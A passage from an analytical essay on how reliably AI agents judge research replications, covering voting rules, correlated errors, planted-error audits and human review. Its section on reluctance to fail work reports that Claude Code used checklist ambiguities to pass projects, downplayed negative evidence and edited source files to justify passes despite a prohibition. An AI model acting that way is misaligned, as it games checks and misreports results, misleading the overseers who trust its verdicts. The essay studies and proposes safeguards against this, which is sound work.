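The experts also rated MechEvalAgent's verdicts and explanations from 1 to 5, averaging above 4.7 for every dimension. These ratings are weak evidence that the extra issues are real. Even C3 averaged above 4, although the experts had disagreed with most of its verdicts when they judged the projects themselves. They may have changed their minds after reading the explanations, or found an explanation reasonable without accepting the verdict. They also knew they were rating their own system, and rated only one of its three runs.

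The number 51 is uncertain. A chart in the appendix gives the average number of issues per project that only MechEvalAgent found: 1.57 for coherence, 2.83 for reproducibility and 0.17 for generalisability. Over 30 projects, that comes to 137 issues. The chart may count every separate fault, such as each broken block of code, while the total of 51 counts checklist items.

A second expert could settle the matter by judging the disputed items without knowing which verdict came from MechEvalAgent.

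### Combining three runs

Failing an item whenever any of the three runs fails it catches more faults, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose each run wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of the three fails it is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%.

The checklist has 11 reproducibility items (C1–C4, RP1–RP4 and DE1–DE3). If mistakes on different items are also independent, the chance that a perfectly sound project fails at least one is

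1 − (1 − 0.143)¹¹ ≈ 82%.

With majority voting over three runs, an item fails only if at least two runs fail it. A sound item then fails 0.7% of the time, and a sound project fails about 8% of the time.

The study's claim that over 90% of projects failed on reproducibility is weak evidence of how many had serious problems. Even if all the work were flawless, a modest error rate, hypothetically 5%, could produce a figure nearly as high. Some failures were certainly real, such as a notebook file that would not open. Counting how many projects failed each item under majority voting would be a better measure.

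In a further analysis, Bai and colleagues applied majority voting, and agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. This change can only turn a fail into a pass, and only for items that a single run had failed. Since agreement rose, the experts must have passed most of the items that changed. Missing error bars and faulty code remained the most common failures.

The calculation above assumes the three runs err independently, but they share a model and a prompt. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly repeated runs of one judge err together, using a correlation ρ that is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the runs are always right or wrong together. On a set of difficult comparisons, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for one family of models and above 0.94 for another. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

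Their method for predicting the effect of correlated votes gives each item its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution. An ambiguous item might mislead nearly every run, while a clear one misleads almost none. With an average error rate of 5%, it gives these false alarms:

| An item fails if | Sound item, ρ = 0 | Sound project, ρ = 0 | Sound item, ρ = 0.7 | Sound project, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
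| The only run fails it | 5% | 43% | 5% | 43% |
| Any of three runs fails it | 14.3% | 82% | 7.3% | 56% |
| At least two of three fail it | 0.7% | 8% | 4.8% | 42% |

When errors are highly correlated across runs, majority voting removes hardly any of them. Nobody has measured this correlation (ρ) for MechEvalAgent. Its three runs gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on most items, but they could agree because they are usually right or because they repeat the same mistakes.

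Combining different models catches more errors than running one model repeatedly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and running the same model three times found no more. All the systems together found 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their findings.

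### A reluctance to fail work

The stricter voting rule makes more sense for an evaluator that tends to let bad work through. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found this tendency when they asked 14 language models to judge feedback on school pupils' Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would still be right about 91% of the time:

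0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 ≈ 0.91.

A rule that rejected feedback when at least four of the 14 models objected caught 30.9% of the invalid items, while a majority vote caught 19.2%. The four-model rule still accepted 95.5% of the valid items. The models are old, and the researchers needed human verdicts to find the best threshold. A tester would also need human verdicts to choose between the two rules for MechEvalAgent.

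Bai and colleagues noticed a similar reluctance in Claude Code. It tended to use ambiguities in the checklist to pass the work, and it sometimes played down negative evidence. In early runs it even edited the project's source files to justify a pass, although the prompt forbade this. It also sometimes changed code during reruns, which carries a similar risk because an evaluator that fixes a bug in its copy may then report that the agent's code works.

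The team responded with three safeguards:

- File restrictions limit what the evaluator can change.
- Version control, which records every change to a file, exposes edits that get past the restrictions.
- A separate agent compares the results of the rerun with the original report, so the agent that ran the code doesn't grade its own work.

The team also made the prompts stricter and reports that the problems nearly disappeared, though the evaluator still occasionally made forbidden changes. The separate agent also runs on Claude Code, so it may miss the same errors as the first.

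*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) uses software to enforce more of the protection. Its system carries out research and saves a checkpoint after each step, and an audit agent can then examine the record. One version of the audit agent has no tools for writing or editing files. Another can run new analyses, but it has read-only access to the original record and saves its work in a separate folder. These restrictions are safer than an instruction not to edit, because they don't depend on the audit agent following instructions.

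### Planting errors

Planted errors give a direct measure of detection, because the testers know exactly what there is to find.

Queen and colleagues tested their audit agents this way. They had three AI research systems build a classifier for stars that vary in brightness, and extracted 50 claims from each system's final report. They then corrupted 25 of each 50, repeating this with five different selections. Some corruptions changed a result or a sample size. Others exaggerated an effect, removed a stated limitation, or claimed a check the system had never run.

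An auditor labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. The researchers scored it with F1, which combines the errors it caught with its false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms).

An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 errors and wrongly flags one true claim scores 48/50, or 0.96. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's full record and 0.268 with only the report.

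The second score is lower than the 0.67 (50/75) an auditor would get by flagging all 50 claims. This doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol judged badly, because "uncertain" is often the right answer without the record, and that answer earned no credit.

How a system organised its record also affected detection. In the record of Kosmos, one of the other two systems, a summary referred to another file for the share of stars with data in a particular colour band. The corrupted report raised that share from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. In the third system's record, evidence about using the same data both to choose a model and to test it was scattered across separate experiments. The corrupted report left out the warning about this reuse, and none of the three auditors given that report noticed. A replication brief could prevent such problems by requiring a link from each claim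 to its supporting file.

Finding these planted errors is easier than evaluating a replication, because the auditor received a list of separate claims and the errors contradicted an otherwise intact record, whereas an agent's own mistakes may run through its plan, code and results. The scoring also treats every original claim as true, so if an auditor found a real error in one, it would be counted as a false alarm. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures whether an auditor can find errors in a record, not whether the science is correct.

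They also tested whether audit agents help people find errors. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to check an AI-written paper containing 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and code but could not use AI tools. The other four also had the saved checkpoints and an audit agent.

| Average per person | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
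| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but the second group had more evidence as well as an AI assistant, so their effects can't be separated. Even this group found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Some of the other errors it reported may have been real, because the paper could have contained errors that nobody planted.

### Subtle errors and clean copies

An evaluator may catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors of three levels of severity in 30 recent papers. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. They also had the AI reviewers judge unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

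One comparison is directly relevant to MechEvalAgent because it involved Claude Code. Given a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report, Claude Code found 28.8% of the errors in astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions and the same model and tools, it found 61.0%. It also wrote and ran 21 substantial Python scripts to check the papers' numbers, whereas it wrote none with the short instruction. It fetched none of the cited papers in either case, although it could have. Evaluators don't necessarily use the tools they have, so testers should make essential checks compulsory.

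For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in unaltered papers were clearly false. Mathematical objections were much less reliable, and across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. Software and AI judges decided which reports were false, so these rates are uncertain.

Missing information may be even harder to detect. In Litvak's study, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. He had removed from one paper a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that some measures might be unreported. A checklist can help by listing specific things to look for. For example, MechEvalAgent easily finds missing error bars because checking for them is part of CS5.

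For replication tasks, a tester could start with a sound "John and Mary" record and make copies with one change each.

| Change to the record | Item that should fail |
|---|---|
| The report gives the circuit's score as 87%, but the notebook has 40% | CS1 |
| The code divides by the circuit's own logit difference instead of the full model's | C2 |
| A data file that the code needs is missing | C1 or RP2 |
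| The explanation of how the agent chose its attention heads is gone | CS4 |
| None | No item |

The tester can use the unchanged copies to measure false alarms. The tester also needs many planted faults, preferably in several projects. An evaluator that catches 16 of 20 has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Planted faults may also differ from the errors agents make on their own, so it makes sense to include faults that experts have confirmed in real runs.

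Testers can use the same set to check a new version of the evaluator, which won't necessarily be better. Yang and colleagues found that newer releases of one AI judge were not reliably more accurate than the ones they replaced.

### What to leave to people

MechEvalAgent usually judged a replication in under 30 minutes, compared with an hour for the experts. For human-written repositories, the experts needed 3.35 hours and MechEvalAgent needed about one hour. Running MechEvalAgent three times in a row on a replication could take longer than one expert would, but it uses computing time instead of the expert's attention.

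Checking code is the obvious task to give to AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several singled out how closely the AI reviewers read the code. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI reviewers had outdone them only in checking code.

Bai and colleagues recommend leaving novelty, contribution and framing to people. In their study, the 20 failures that only experts noticed involved interpretation and scope. For example, when testing whether a finding carried over to a new model, MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only that the early layers had a similar general function. The experts thought this was too shallow to show that the finding generalised.

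An evaluator also needs to know the subject. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent treated genes as members of the same family if their names began with the same letters, such as "CD". A later audit found the mistake, which undermined that round's conclusion. Code like this can run without errors and give the same result every time, so an evaluator has to know that the names don't indicate a shared origin to see what is wrong.

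In a replication task, a human expert should decide whether a departure from the brief was reasonable and whether the experiment gave the hypothesis a fair test. The expert should also resolve the items on which the automated runs disagree, since Bai and colleagues suggest using disagreement as a signal for closer inspection. At the stability they report, the runs would disagree on roughly two of the 23 checklist items per project. The expert should check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well, because three runs of the same model can all miss the same fault.
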